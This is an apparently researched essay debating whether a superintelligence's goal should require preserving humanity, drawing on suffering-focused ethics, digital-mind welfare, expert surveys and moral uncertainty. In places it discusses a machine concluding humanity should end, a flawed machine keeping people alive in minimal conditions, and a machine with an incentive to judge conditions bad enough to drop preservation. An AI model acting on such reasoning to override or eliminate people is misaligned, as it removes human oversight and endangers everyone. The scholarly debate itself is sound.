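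But technology may remove most of the practical reasons to take animals into space. By the time people can settle other stars, they will probably be able to grow meat without animals and visit convincing virtual forests. Machines are also easier to send than animals, and a civilisation that can take planets apart for materials may see little point in terraforming them.

Seeding with microbes depends on even more conditions. The microbes would have to reach a lifeless planet, survive there and evolve into animals that can feel, which could take billions of years, without anyone dismantling or settling the planet in the meantime. The Effective Altruism Forum essay, which describes itself as very speculative, considers all these scenarios fairly unlikely and takes them seriously only because the numbers are so large.

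A preserve for humanity might make widespread terraforming more likely. The essay suggests that such terraforming is most plausible if a superintelligence obeys people who want to settle space only with humans and other living things, which is close to Bostrom's picture of a galaxy where people and animals thrive. In an unprotected future, faster and more efficient machines might crowd out wildlife, but in the preserve the superintelligence would keep those machines away.

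Tomasik noted that people who write about new ecosystems almost always ignore the animals' feelings. He compared future settlers to God, whom theologians have to defend for creating a world with so much cruelty. O'Brien (2024) argues in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* that the usual case for caring about the long-term future applies at least as well to animals as to humans. In the forum essay, animals also matter, but digital minds take priority because they could be far more numerous, since they can use resources more efficiently and live where no animal could.

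### How software could suffer

All the main routes to digital suffering assume that a computer program can feel something, which some philosophers deny. If it can, the most obvious danger is labour. A company could copy a good worker a million times, and unlike human workers, the copies couldn't leave. Whether they suffered would depend on how hard it is to build a capable mind that doesn't. Even a selfish employer might use such minds if they were easy to build, but many employers might not bother if building them were difficult or reduced performance.

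Research could also cause suffering. A civilisation that wanted to know how alien societies develop could simulate the evolution of life in detail. If the simulated animals were conscious, the program would recreate millions of years of hunger and disease, and making the animals more comfortable would spoil the results. People might also use digital minds as they now use laboratory animals, to test drugs or psychological theories.

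Entertainment is another possible source of suffering. Players of today's computer games kill thousands of characters who feel nothing. Sotala and Gloor imagined future games in which the characters are conscious and exist only for players to hurt, so that a popular game could have far more victims than players. Even people who aren't cruel might play them, assuming, as players do now, that nobody is being hurt.

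Distress in software might be impossible to see, so people could create suffering in a program without noticing. A system trained to be cheerful could sound content while suffering, and a system could also beg for mercy while feeling nothing. The simpler a program can be and still suffer, the more often people will make this mistake. Suffering will be much rarer if it requires something more complicated, such as a program having a particular kind of model of itself.

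Sotala and Gloor also suggested why such programs might have bad feelings without good ones. According to one psychological theory, fear and disgust prompt specific reactions, while joy encourages play and helps an animal build skills and friendships for later. A controller who wanted obedient specialists would have a use for fear but perhaps not for joy. This argument assumes that feelings would have the same functions in software as in animals, and nobody knows whether they would.

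### Room for 10<sup>58</sup> lives

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that a single star could power 10<sup>25</sup> human-like minds at once. If one in a trillion of them lived in torment, that would be 10 trillion minds, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing a civilisation could do with all the matter and energy it could ever reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the result as at least 10<sup>85</sup> operations, enough to simulate 10<sup>58</sup> human lives. That is 10<sup>27</sup> operations per life, or about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> a second over a century. Other estimates put the brain at around 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which would allow about 300 times as many lives.

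These figures describe how many lives could be supported. To reach 10<sup>58</sup>, a civilisation would have to settle everything within reach, devote it all to computing and use all of that computing to simulate people. The simulated people would also have to be conscious. Different assumptions could easily raise or lower the total by a factor of a billion, but the lower total would still be 10<sup>49</sup> lives.

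The scale of suffering depends on how much each mind experiences as well as how many minds there are. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin noted that electronic circuits are far faster than nerve cells, so a digital mind might go through several lifetimes of experience in a few hours. A brief malfunction in such a mind could cause as much suffering as a long human illness.

Dividing Bostrom's figure evenly among 20 billion reachable galaxies gives 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> lives per galaxy. This is a rough upper limit for the preserve, because people who kept their biological bodies would each use far more resources than digital minds. But sparing humanity would not in itself stop people from uploading themselves or creating digital workers.

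### What experts expect from the first digital minds

Researchers have asked experts whether people will create digital minds and how those minds will feel, because no calculation shows either. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 who study digital minds, 18 who work on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 4 with no specific expertise. They counted only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

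The median participant thought digital minds were 90% likely to be possible in principle. The median probabilities that somebody would have created one were:

| By | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The median date for an even chance was also 2050 in a larger survey of AI researchers and in another of the American public, although those surveys did not require a human level of welfare.

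Participants then assumed that a machine-learning system would become the first digital mind by 2040, and estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. The median answers were two years for a million humans, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion. The argument for such fast growth is that anyone with enough computers to train one digital mind can probably run many copies. If a human-like mind needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a trillion of them need 10<sup>27</sup>, which some participants thought might be available by then. Others expected much slower growth, and the average estimate among those who thought digital minds would ever match a billion humans was 89 years.

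Fifty-two participants rated the expected balance of welfare for all digital minds ten years after the first one, from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the mean 4.4, but 20% expected a negative balance. Optimists thought that designers would build minds to enjoy their work, perhaps because happy systems would be more productive or sell better, and that digital minds might be able to edit out their own distress. Pessimists expected designers to care more about usefulness than happiness, and users to mistreat minds that had no legal protection. Some also worried that training might be painful if it works through reward and punishment. The median estimate was that only 10% of digital minds' welfare would occur before release, but a few participants thought training might involve most of the minds' intense experiences.

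Failure to recognize digital minds may be a serious problem. The median participant expected people to create only 37% of digital minds deliberately, though answers clustered at both extremes. Participants generally expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds can feel.

Caviola and Saad warned that their sample probably included too many people who consider digital minds important. This could bias the answers about welfare in either direction, because such people might be especially hopeful or especially worried. A bigger limitation is that the forecasts cover only ten years. A preserve could last for billions of years, and in that time both the minds and the people in charge of them would change beyond recognition.

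The slightly positive average is also compatible with a great deal of suffering. If digital minds had the welfare capacity of a trillion humans, with 99% of it in happy lives and 1% in miserable ones, the balance would be overwhelmingly positive, but there would still be as much misery as in the lives of 10 billion miserable people.

### Good intentions and easy harm

The best-known reason for optimism about the longer term concerns people's motives. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that people sometimes do good things because they are good but rarely do bad things because they are bad. Even those who commit atrocities usually want something else, such as power or status. He considered the best futures much more likely than the worst, because many people would work towards a perfect future and almost none would work towards the worst possible one. He took this as some reason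 to think the future has positive expected value, though he accepted that the worst future would be much worse than the best would be good, because the worst experiences are more intense than the best.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu replied in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), accepting MacAskill's claim about motives but denying, for two reasons, that it supports his conclusion.

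Comparing the best and worst futures settles very little unless one also knows what an ordinary future would be like. For example, if the best future is worth 100 and has a 10% chance, while the worst is worth −1,000 and has a 0.1% chance, the best adds 10 to the expected value and the worst subtracts 1. Other futures have the remaining 89.9% of the probability. If they average −20, the total is about −9, and if they average 20, it is about 27.

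Persson and Savulescu's other reason is that causing harm is easier than doing good. A driver could kill many people today by steering into a crowd but has no comparable chance to save as many. Humans have invented weapons that could kill billions, but nothing that could help people as much so quickly. A living body or an ecosystem works only if many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People favour themselves and those close to them, so they will often harm others as a side effect, and their mistakes will do more harm than good. If any such catastrophe were coming, Persson and Savulescu thought it would be better for all human life to end painlessly first.

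The reply is convincing about the middle futures but less so about lasting misery. Most of Persson and Savulescu's examples are of destruction, which usually leaves fewer beings to suffer. A bomb that wiped out a civilisation, for example, would also wipe out its factory farms. To keep vast numbers of minds in misery for billions of years, somebody would have to maintain and power the computers, and would need a reason to do so. The best example for pessimists is therefore a system that its owners benefit from even though everyone in it suffers, such as a battery farm.

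Systems like factory farming may not last. Sotala and Gloor quote the view that people are "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people tolerate factory farming because it is the cheapest way to get meat, and will give it up once there is a cheaper one. But the pursuit of efficiency could also cause suffering, if the cheapest workers turned out to be ones who suffer.

Shulman argues for optimism on different grounds. If he is right that pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, minds built for one or the other could outweigh all ordinary minds. A civilisation in which people were only slightly more kind than cruel might put 1% of its resources into bliss and 0.1% into torment, producing ten times as much bliss as torment. However, Sotala and Gloor point out that the same technology makes astronomical suffering more likely, since somebody might use torment to blackmail those who care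 about it. If Shulman is right, a negative total is less likely but a vast amount of agony is more likely, so classical utilitarians have far more reason to be reassured than anyone with a lexical threshold view.

### How rare would misery have to be?

Whether a future that is good on balance is also better than nothing depends on the view. Suppose people filled the Milky Way with 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> lives, the galaxy's share of Bostrom's total, and each miserable life were as bad as a happy one is good. For the lexical threshold view, suppose also that the miserable lives are beyond the threshold and that it takes ten billion of them to outweigh any amount of good. Mogensen's argument makes that number reasonable if some populations can't be compared.

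| View | The human galaxy is net negative if the share of miserable lives is above |
|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | 50% |
| Weighted, suffering counts 3 times | 25% |
| Weighted, suffering counts 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| Lexical threshold | 1 in 5 × 10<sup>37</sup> |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | zero, and any suffering in a happy life counts too |

For the first three rows, better evidence about the future could change the answer. Someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness and expects 5% of future lives to be miserable should regard the human galaxy as good. Any estimate of that share is speculative, because the experts' forecasts stop ten years after the first digital mind.

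On a lexical threshold view, the conclusion depends mostly on Bostrom's arithmetic and the view itself, and very little on whether people in general turn out to be kind. Nobody can predict the distant future to within one part in 10<sup>37</sup>, and if people used the galaxy close to fully, almost any realistic rate of accidents, crimes or unnoticed distress would exceed that limit. A smaller population would loosen the limit, but with 10<sup>25</sup> minds around a single star, it would still be one in a million billion.

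The only remaining hope is that no life would ever cross the threshold, which Mogensen considered possible if the threshold is extreme enough. Biology limits how much and how long humans and animals can suffer, but digital minds might not have such limits. Sotala and Gloor warned that future technology could create states of mind worse than anything a living brain can produce, so a digital mind might reach a threshold that no one on Earth ever has.

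## Whether suffering-focused views favour dropping the requirement

Even if a galaxy of people would be worse than an empty one, it could still be better than the available alternatives. Someone who concludes that humanity's share would be net negative therefore hasn't shown that a superintelligence should be free to end it. They also need to know what the superintelligence would do without a preservation requirement and how other people would react to the lack of one.

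### Keeping people without keeping much suffering

In Metzinger's main scenario, the machine concludes that humanity should end. Gloor prefers another of Metzinger's scenarios, in which AI uses technology to abolish suffering in us or our descendants. If this abolished all suffering, a strict negative utilitarian would have no objection to a preserve, because on that view only the resulting suffering counts against sparing humanity. On a weighted view, with the earlier illustrative figures, sparing the Milky Way would still mean a loss equal to 0.9 galaxies of hedonium, however heavily suffering counted.

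Gloor doesn't ask for quite so much. He thinks that any vision of the future after advanced AI that takes suffering seriously should meet three criteria:

- It is cooperative, with the broadest possible support.
- It includes comparatively little suffering.
- The plans for achieving it have safeguards against catastrophic failure.

Gloor chose the word "comparatively" on purpose. Some people's idea of utopia includes rock climbing, with its fear and aching muscles, and Gloor thinks it would be extremely uncooperative for people with suffering-focused values to object. He thinks they should compare such a utopia with the other futures that might realistically happen. A strict negative utilitarian still has to count any suffering in it as a loss, but can accept that loss if insisting on a future without suffering would make a much worse one more likely.

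Gloor also warns that near-perfect outcomes may be very unlikely, so people who want to reduce suffering may gain most from the third criterion. Plans for utopia can be fragile, and he wants to avoid any in which a small mistake would leave things much worse than if nobody had aimed for an excellent future.

Nearly all the suffering that the requirement could allow would come from people's freedom to create other beings that suffer, so much depends on whether it protects that freedom. Suppose the machine divides the Milky Way equally among 8 billion people and lets them use their shares however they like. If one in a million of them fills a share with miserable minds, there could be up to 5 × 10<sup>41</sup> miserable lives, going by the galaxy's portion of Bostrom's estimate. Now suppose the same 8 billion people can live as they please but can't add to their number or create animals or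 digital minds. Even if all of them were wretched, there would be only 8 billion miserable lives at a time.

A rule that protected only human existence would avoid this drawback, but few people would want it. The machine could comply by keeping a few thousand people asleep, or by altering everyone's mind against their will. Many people would see little difference between either outcome and extinction, so the plan would fail Gloor's first criterion. Abolishing suffering might also remove things people value, since it is unclear whether someone who could never grieve would still love anyone.

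A requirement could instead protect people's freedom to run their own lives but not their freedom to make others suffer. This would keep most of what people want from survival. Strict negative utilitarians would still regret every accident and bereavement. People with a lexical threshold view would object only to suffering beyond the threshold, which a superintelligence might be able to prevent almost entirely with reliable pain relief.

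The machine would need permission to intervene, though. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, cites an argument by the political scientist Daniel Deudney and by Torres that a civilisation spread across space would probably end up in continual war, because its scattered powers would always fear being destroyed by one another. A superintelligence with no rivals could keep the peace, but not if the requirement meant leaving people alone.

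### What would take humanity's place

Killing everyone on Earth would not guarantee an empty galaxy. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) points out that another intelligent species could evolve here in the hundreds of millions of years Earth has left, or aliens could settle the space humans would have used. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such a civilisation to be worse than ours by our standards. What people would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are more likely to share those values than another species is. Someone who thinks human settlement of space would be bad should therefore expect settlement by others to be even worse.

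Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends suffering-focused views, replied in 2021 that this isn't enough. Let *p* be the probability that somebody else settles the region if humans die out, and let *x* be how many times worse their settlement would be than ours. If human settlement would be bad, humanity's survival improves matters only if

*x* > 1/*p*

If *p* is 20%, the others must be more than five times as bad as humans. DiGiovanni saw no good evidence that they would be, because the evolutionary pressures that made people somewhat compassionate could have the same effect elsewhere.

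He added that latecomers would reach less of the universe. This makes little difference for a new species on Earth. At Ord's rate of about three galaxies lost each year, a delay of 100 million years would put 300 million galaxies out of reach, or 1.5% of the 20 billion now reachable. Aliens who needed several billion years would lose a large share of those galaxies.

The argument about successors applies best to extinction by a pandemic or an asteroid. A superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and if it worked as intended, it could stop any later civilisation from causing great suffering. A suffering-focused designer has more reason to worry about a machine that doesn't work as intended.

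Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that an AI with goals unrelated to ours would probably settle space and might create many digital minds as tools without caring how they felt. They expect a future guided by human values to be better on almost every moral view. DiGiovanni is less sure and thinks, very tentatively, that such an AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Such an AI would create minds only when they were useful to it, whereas people might also create them for company, for entertainment or out of love for nature.

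A preservation requirement might even make a flawed machine more dangerous. A machine that obeyed the requirement but was otherwise indifferent to people could keep them alive for billions of years in whatever conditions required the fewest resources, whereas without the requirement it might have killed them quickly. This would be a "near miss" of the kind described earlier.

Survival is a better safeguard if people can still correct the machine. Gloor has recommended that early AI systems remain open to correction and not try to implement a complete account of human values at once. A requirement that preserved people's ability to correct the machine would give them a chance to notice suffering that the designers had overlooked. They could also make things worse, for example by ordering the machine to stop protecting digital minds.

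### Would people relieve more suffering than they cause?

Humans are the only species known to have tried to reduce suffering in others on a large scale. Vinding (2015), in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, used this to argue that even negative utilitarians should not aim for extinction, because minimising suffering requires humanity to engage with the world instead of opting out of it.

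Brauner and Grosse-Holz extended the idea to the rest of the universe, which may already contain beings whose suffering people could relieve. They give the speculative examples that we might live in a simulation and find a way to affect beings outside it, or come to care about things that nobody now considers capable of suffering. They expect most of the benefit to come from possibilities nobody has thought of yet.

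Like MacAskill, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that hardly anyone wants misery for its own sake. In a rough calculation, they assumed that future people would spend 40 times as many resources on aims we would share after reflection as on the opposite aims. They found that, on this assumption, humanity's survival would relieve more suffering than it caused.

DiGiovanni thought the ratio should be at most 10, since future people who sincerely want to help may still increase suffering, for instance by spreading life because they think it is good. When he changed only this number, the result reversed. Because the result depends on whether an unknown ratio is nearer to 40 or to 10, it doesn't justify much confidence in either direction.

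The same problem arises with wild animals. If people stayed on Earth and used biotechnology to improve animals' lives, there could be far less suffering than if humanity vanished. DiGiovanni considered this one of the best suffering-focused arguments for survival. But a one in a million chance that people will spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth would add one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation, enough to cancel the benefit of ending all wild-animal suffering here.

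Brauner and Grosse-Holz found that keeping open the option to decide later, with more knowledge, whether to settle space has only a small value. In their model, the value of the future most likely lay between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option to hold back was worth only 0.07. The option is least useful in the futures where it is most needed, because cruel or indifferent rulers would expand regardless, and people wise enough to cancel a harmful expansion would probably have expanded humanely anyway.

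Brauner and Grosse-Holz accepted that settling space looks bad on strongly suffering-focused views, at least if the universe contains no suffering that people could relieve. They still saw benefits in work to prevent extinction, because it also prevents smaller catastrophes that could leave survivors with worse values or a more dangerous arms race. They estimated this side effect to be about half as important as preventing extinction itself. For someone with a strongly suffering-focused and otherwise unusual view who did not expect to change their mind, they judged targeted work on extinction risks "somewhat unexciting or neutral". They made an exception for extinction caused by AI, because the AI would probably go on to settle space.

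DiGiovanni replied that anyone who wants more peace and cooperation can promote them directly, without also making space settlement more likely. But he opposed any attempt to increase the risk of extinction. He disagrees with Brauner and Grosse-Holz about how much effort to put into human survival, though neither side proposes causing extinction.

The case for humans as rescuers is also much weaker once a superintelligence could do the rescuing by itself. People would still be needed if it acted only on human wishes, but a superintelligence with the moral rightness target wouldn't be limited to those wishes. A suffering-focused designer of such a system would have to defend the preservation requirement on other grounds.

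### Compromise with people who want to survive

Most people want humanity to continue, and those who give priority to suffering have to share the world with them. A compromise can leave both sides better off if they care about different things. Suppose one group mainly wants humanity to survive, while another mainly wants to prevent the 1,000 units of suffering that an unrestricted human galaxy would contain. They compete to control the first superintelligence, with even odds, and the winner gets everything it wants. This competition carries a 50% chance of human extinction and an expected 500 units of suffering.

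The groups could instead agree that humanity will survive under limits that reduce the suffering to 50 units. The first group then gets certain survival in return for accepting some restrictions, and the second gets a reduction in expected suffering from 500 units to 50. A strict negative utilitarian should accept this deal, and so should someone with a lexical threshold view if the units are lives beyond the threshold. Neither has to agree that human happiness is worth anything.

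Vinding argues that cooperation allows compromises like this, makes others more willing to join efforts to reduce suffering, and weakens some of the main causes of s-risks. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, he says that success "all but surely requires a firm commitment to non-aggression and non-violence", though he would allow defence against attackers. A movement known for wanting everyone dead would find few allies for its other proposals. A failed attempt to cause extinction might also leave a more violent world in which compassion had less influence.

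Gloor has a moral reason as well as a strategic one. He thinks morality includes both care for those who suffer and respect for other people's life goals, and most people's goals include not dying and having their families survive. He also points out that there are usually several ways to prevent the same suffering. If 1% of a future population would be miserable because of a defect in its institutions, almost everyone could support repairing the defect, but very few would support preventing the whole population from existing.

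Bergman, who argues that some suffering can't be outweighed by any amount of happiness, rejects attempts to cause extinction because he isn't certain of his own view and because he values cooperation. He also thinks such attempts would be very unlikely to succeed, because killing all humans would leave the wild animals, and if someone killed those too, life could evolve again or aliens could arrive.

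He also warns about acts that can't be undone. Suppose ten people each have the power to destroy the world, and each separately estimates whether that would be good. If nine decide against it and one mistakenly decides in favour, the world still ends. The person most inclined to act decides for everybody, so anyone who finds the case convincing should suspect that they are the one who is mistaken. Gloor notes that this kind of danger can arise even among people with the same values, since two people who weigh suffering equally can disagree about how the future will go, and neither would gain if they sabotaged each other's work.

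Several of these reasons depend on human weakness. A superintelligence without rivals would not need allies and might have nothing to fear from retaliation. It might also be able to destroy every living thing, prevent life from evolving again and keep watch for aliens, which would remove Bergman's practical objection. If such a machine accepted a strict suffering-focused view, a bargain made before it was built would give it no reason to keep humanity alive unless the bargain was part of its goal.

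The machine's designers need other people's cooperation, which gives them a reason to write the preservation requirement into its goal at the start. If they openly planned to leave the requirement out, nearly everyone would have reason to stop them, and if they hid the plan, they would risk the conflict and mistrust that Vinding wants to reduce. Building the requirement into the goal can also make the compromise last after one side has lost the power to enforce it.

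But a suffering-focused negotiator shouldn't accept just any rule. In the example, the deal was better than a contest because it cut suffering from 1,000 units to 50. If it had left 600, a strict negative utilitarian would have done better with an even chance of winning, if the contest itself caused less than 100 units of suffering. The argument from compromise therefore supports a requirement with limits on suffering much more strongly than giving people a galaxy in which anything is allowed.

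### Uncertainty about which view is right

Moral uncertainty doesn't favour keeping humanity if it is only between classical and strict negative utilitarianism. A classical utilitarian machine would rather have hedonium in the Milky Way, and a strict negative utilitarian machine would rather have nothing there that could suffer, so averaging the two views still gives a verdict against the preserve.

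Support for the preservation requirement has to come from other moral views, such as those that forbid killing innocent people or that value human achievement for its own sake. DiGiovanni observed that most duty-based views would strongly condemn deliberately raising the risk of extinction but would not necessarily require anyone to work on lowering it. Leaving out the requirement falls somewhere between raising the risk and failing to lower it, because the designers would not kill anyone themselves but would start a machine knowing that it might.

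Vinding's discussion of "omission bias" suggests that the designers could not excuse themselves so easily. Few people would accept a hundred dollars if it meant a stranger would be tortured for an hour, yet many would hesitate to pay a hundred dollars to prevent the same torture. Vinding thinks people judge the harm they allow much too leniently. If he is right, designers bear much of the responsibility for the deaths if they leave out the requirement, but also for whatever suffering the preserve contains if they include it.

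How much influence each view should have depends on how one compares their stakes. Each theory ranks futures and determines how large one gap in value is relative to another, but it doesn't determine how its units compare with another theory's. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrated the problem with the unbounded view, the view with both a ceiling and a floor, and the view with only a ceiling, which behaves like a suffering-focused view when the stakes are very large.

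In their example, all three views give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The first two give the worst feasible future −1, but the third gives it −10,000. If each view is equally likely to be right, the worst future has an average value of −3,334. A chance of about 1 in 3,300 of the worst future is then enough to make survival no better than extinction, even if the best future is otherwise certain.

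Now suppose instead that the gap between extinction and the worst future is the same size on all three views. The worst future is then worth −1 on each view, and the best future is worth only 0.0001 on the third. The average value of the best future is 0.67, so a 40% chance of the worst future would cancel it. The views and their probabilities are the same as before, but the tolerable risk is more than a thousand times greater.

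The same choice affects how much a weighted view influences the result. Suppose a machine gives equal probability to classical utilitarianism and to a view on which suffering counts 1,000 times as much as happiness. Suppose also that the worst feasible future contains as many units of suffering as the best contains of happiness. The table shows the weight on suffering that results from averaging the two views on different scales, and the loss from sparing the Milky Way at each weight if *g* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.01.

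| What both views treat as equally important | Combined weight on suffering | Cost in galaxies of hedonium |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | about 500 | 5.9 |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | about 3 | 0.93 |
| The typical spread in value across possible futures | about 2.4 | 0.92 |
| The gap between extinction and the worst future | about 2 | 0.92 |

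The third row assumes that happiness and suffering vary independently and by the same amount across possible futures. For strict negative utilitarianism, the last three rows would be almost the same. The first scale can't include that view, because strict negative utilitarianism ranks no future above extinction.

On the first scale, the combined verdict is that the human galaxy is net negative, because its suffering outweighs its happiness at any weight above 10. On the other three, the human galaxy is good on balance, though worse than hedonium. None of the losses is large compared with 20 billion galaxies. Because the human galaxy in this example contains relatively little suffering, a view's share of influence matters less than it would if people filled the galaxy with miserable minds.

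MacAskill and Moorhouse rejected the methods that fix the gap between two extreme futures. Astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under these methods, that discovery would have cut the influence of a view without limits on value to less than a billionth of what it was, even though nobody had learned anything new about ethics. MacAskill and Moorhouse found it more plausible to equalise the spread, which is meant to stop any theory from generally having higher stakes than the others. On that scale, their cautious plan came out slightly better than their bold one.

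Classical and strict negative utilitarians seem to agree about suffering, and matching their theories on that basis gives the same result as the last row of the table. This looks like the fairest method for two theories that differ only on whether happiness counts. But a supporter of the weighted view could reply that they disagree with classical utilitarians about how bad suffering is, not about how good happiness is. If so, the first row is correct for their view, and suffering gets about 250 times as much weight as in the last row. MacAskill and Moorhouse drew no firm conclusion about which comparison is right.

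### Limits that a requirement could include

The preservation requirement says only that humanity must continue. Its supporters could add limits that would remove much of the suffering-focused case against it while leaving people most of what they want. They could combine several of these:

| Limit | Suffering it would prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to endure extreme suffering against their will | The worst human lives | The machine must monitor everyone closely enough to intervene |
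| No wildlife beyond Earth | Hunger, disease and early death on millions of planets | It leaves Earth's animals as they are and offends people who want life to spread |
| No new digital minds unless they are very likely to have good lives | Suffering workers, test subjects and game characters | Nobody has a reliable test for feelings in software |
| No settlement beyond the Solar System | Nearly all suffering that depends on large numbers | People give up almost the whole galaxy |

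The last limit, confining humanity to the Solar System, is the simplest to check and requires the greatest sacrifice from people who hope for a vast civilisation. If the Milky Way has 500 billion stars, this limit reduces the potential scale of suffering by a factor of about 500 billion. A strict negative utilitarian would still prefer an empty Solar System, but the remaining harm would be tiny compared with that of a galaxy of miserable minds. For people who only want their families and their culture to survive, the Solar System might be enough.

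Limits on wildlife and digital minds don't have to be permanent. The machine could lift each limit after research has shown how to avoid serious suffering, much as some philosophers propose a pause on seeding planets. A complete ban on digital minds would prevent people from uploading themselves, and some may consider uploading their best chance of a long life. A narrower rule could let people upload but forbid unlimited copying, since the scale of possible suffering depends on the number of copies.

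Any such limit also needs a definition of suffering, and fixing that definition too early could be disastrous. If it left out simple digital minds that turned out to feel pain, the machine might permit vast numbers of them. The limits should therefore be revisable, but if people could revise them at will, a cruel majority could remove them.

The order of the rules matters too. If the limit on suffering always came first, a machine that couldn't prevent every headache would have to break the promise to preserve humanity. If preservation always came first, the machine would have to keep people alive even when it could offer them only torment. The machine could instead preserve humanity first and then choose the future with the least suffering, with an exception to preservation when conditions are so bad that people would rather die. Someone has to decide how bad those conditions must be, and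 a machine whose goals favoured getting rid of people would have an incentive to judge them bad enough. The exception would be safer if it applied only when the people affected agreed.

Consent also affects what the machine should do if people choose to stop having children. A rule that humanity must continue no matter what would require the machine to create new people against that choice. A rule that only forbade killing people or pressuring them not to have children would allow the peaceful extinction that Benatar and Häyry favour, while still protecting everyone who wanted to live.
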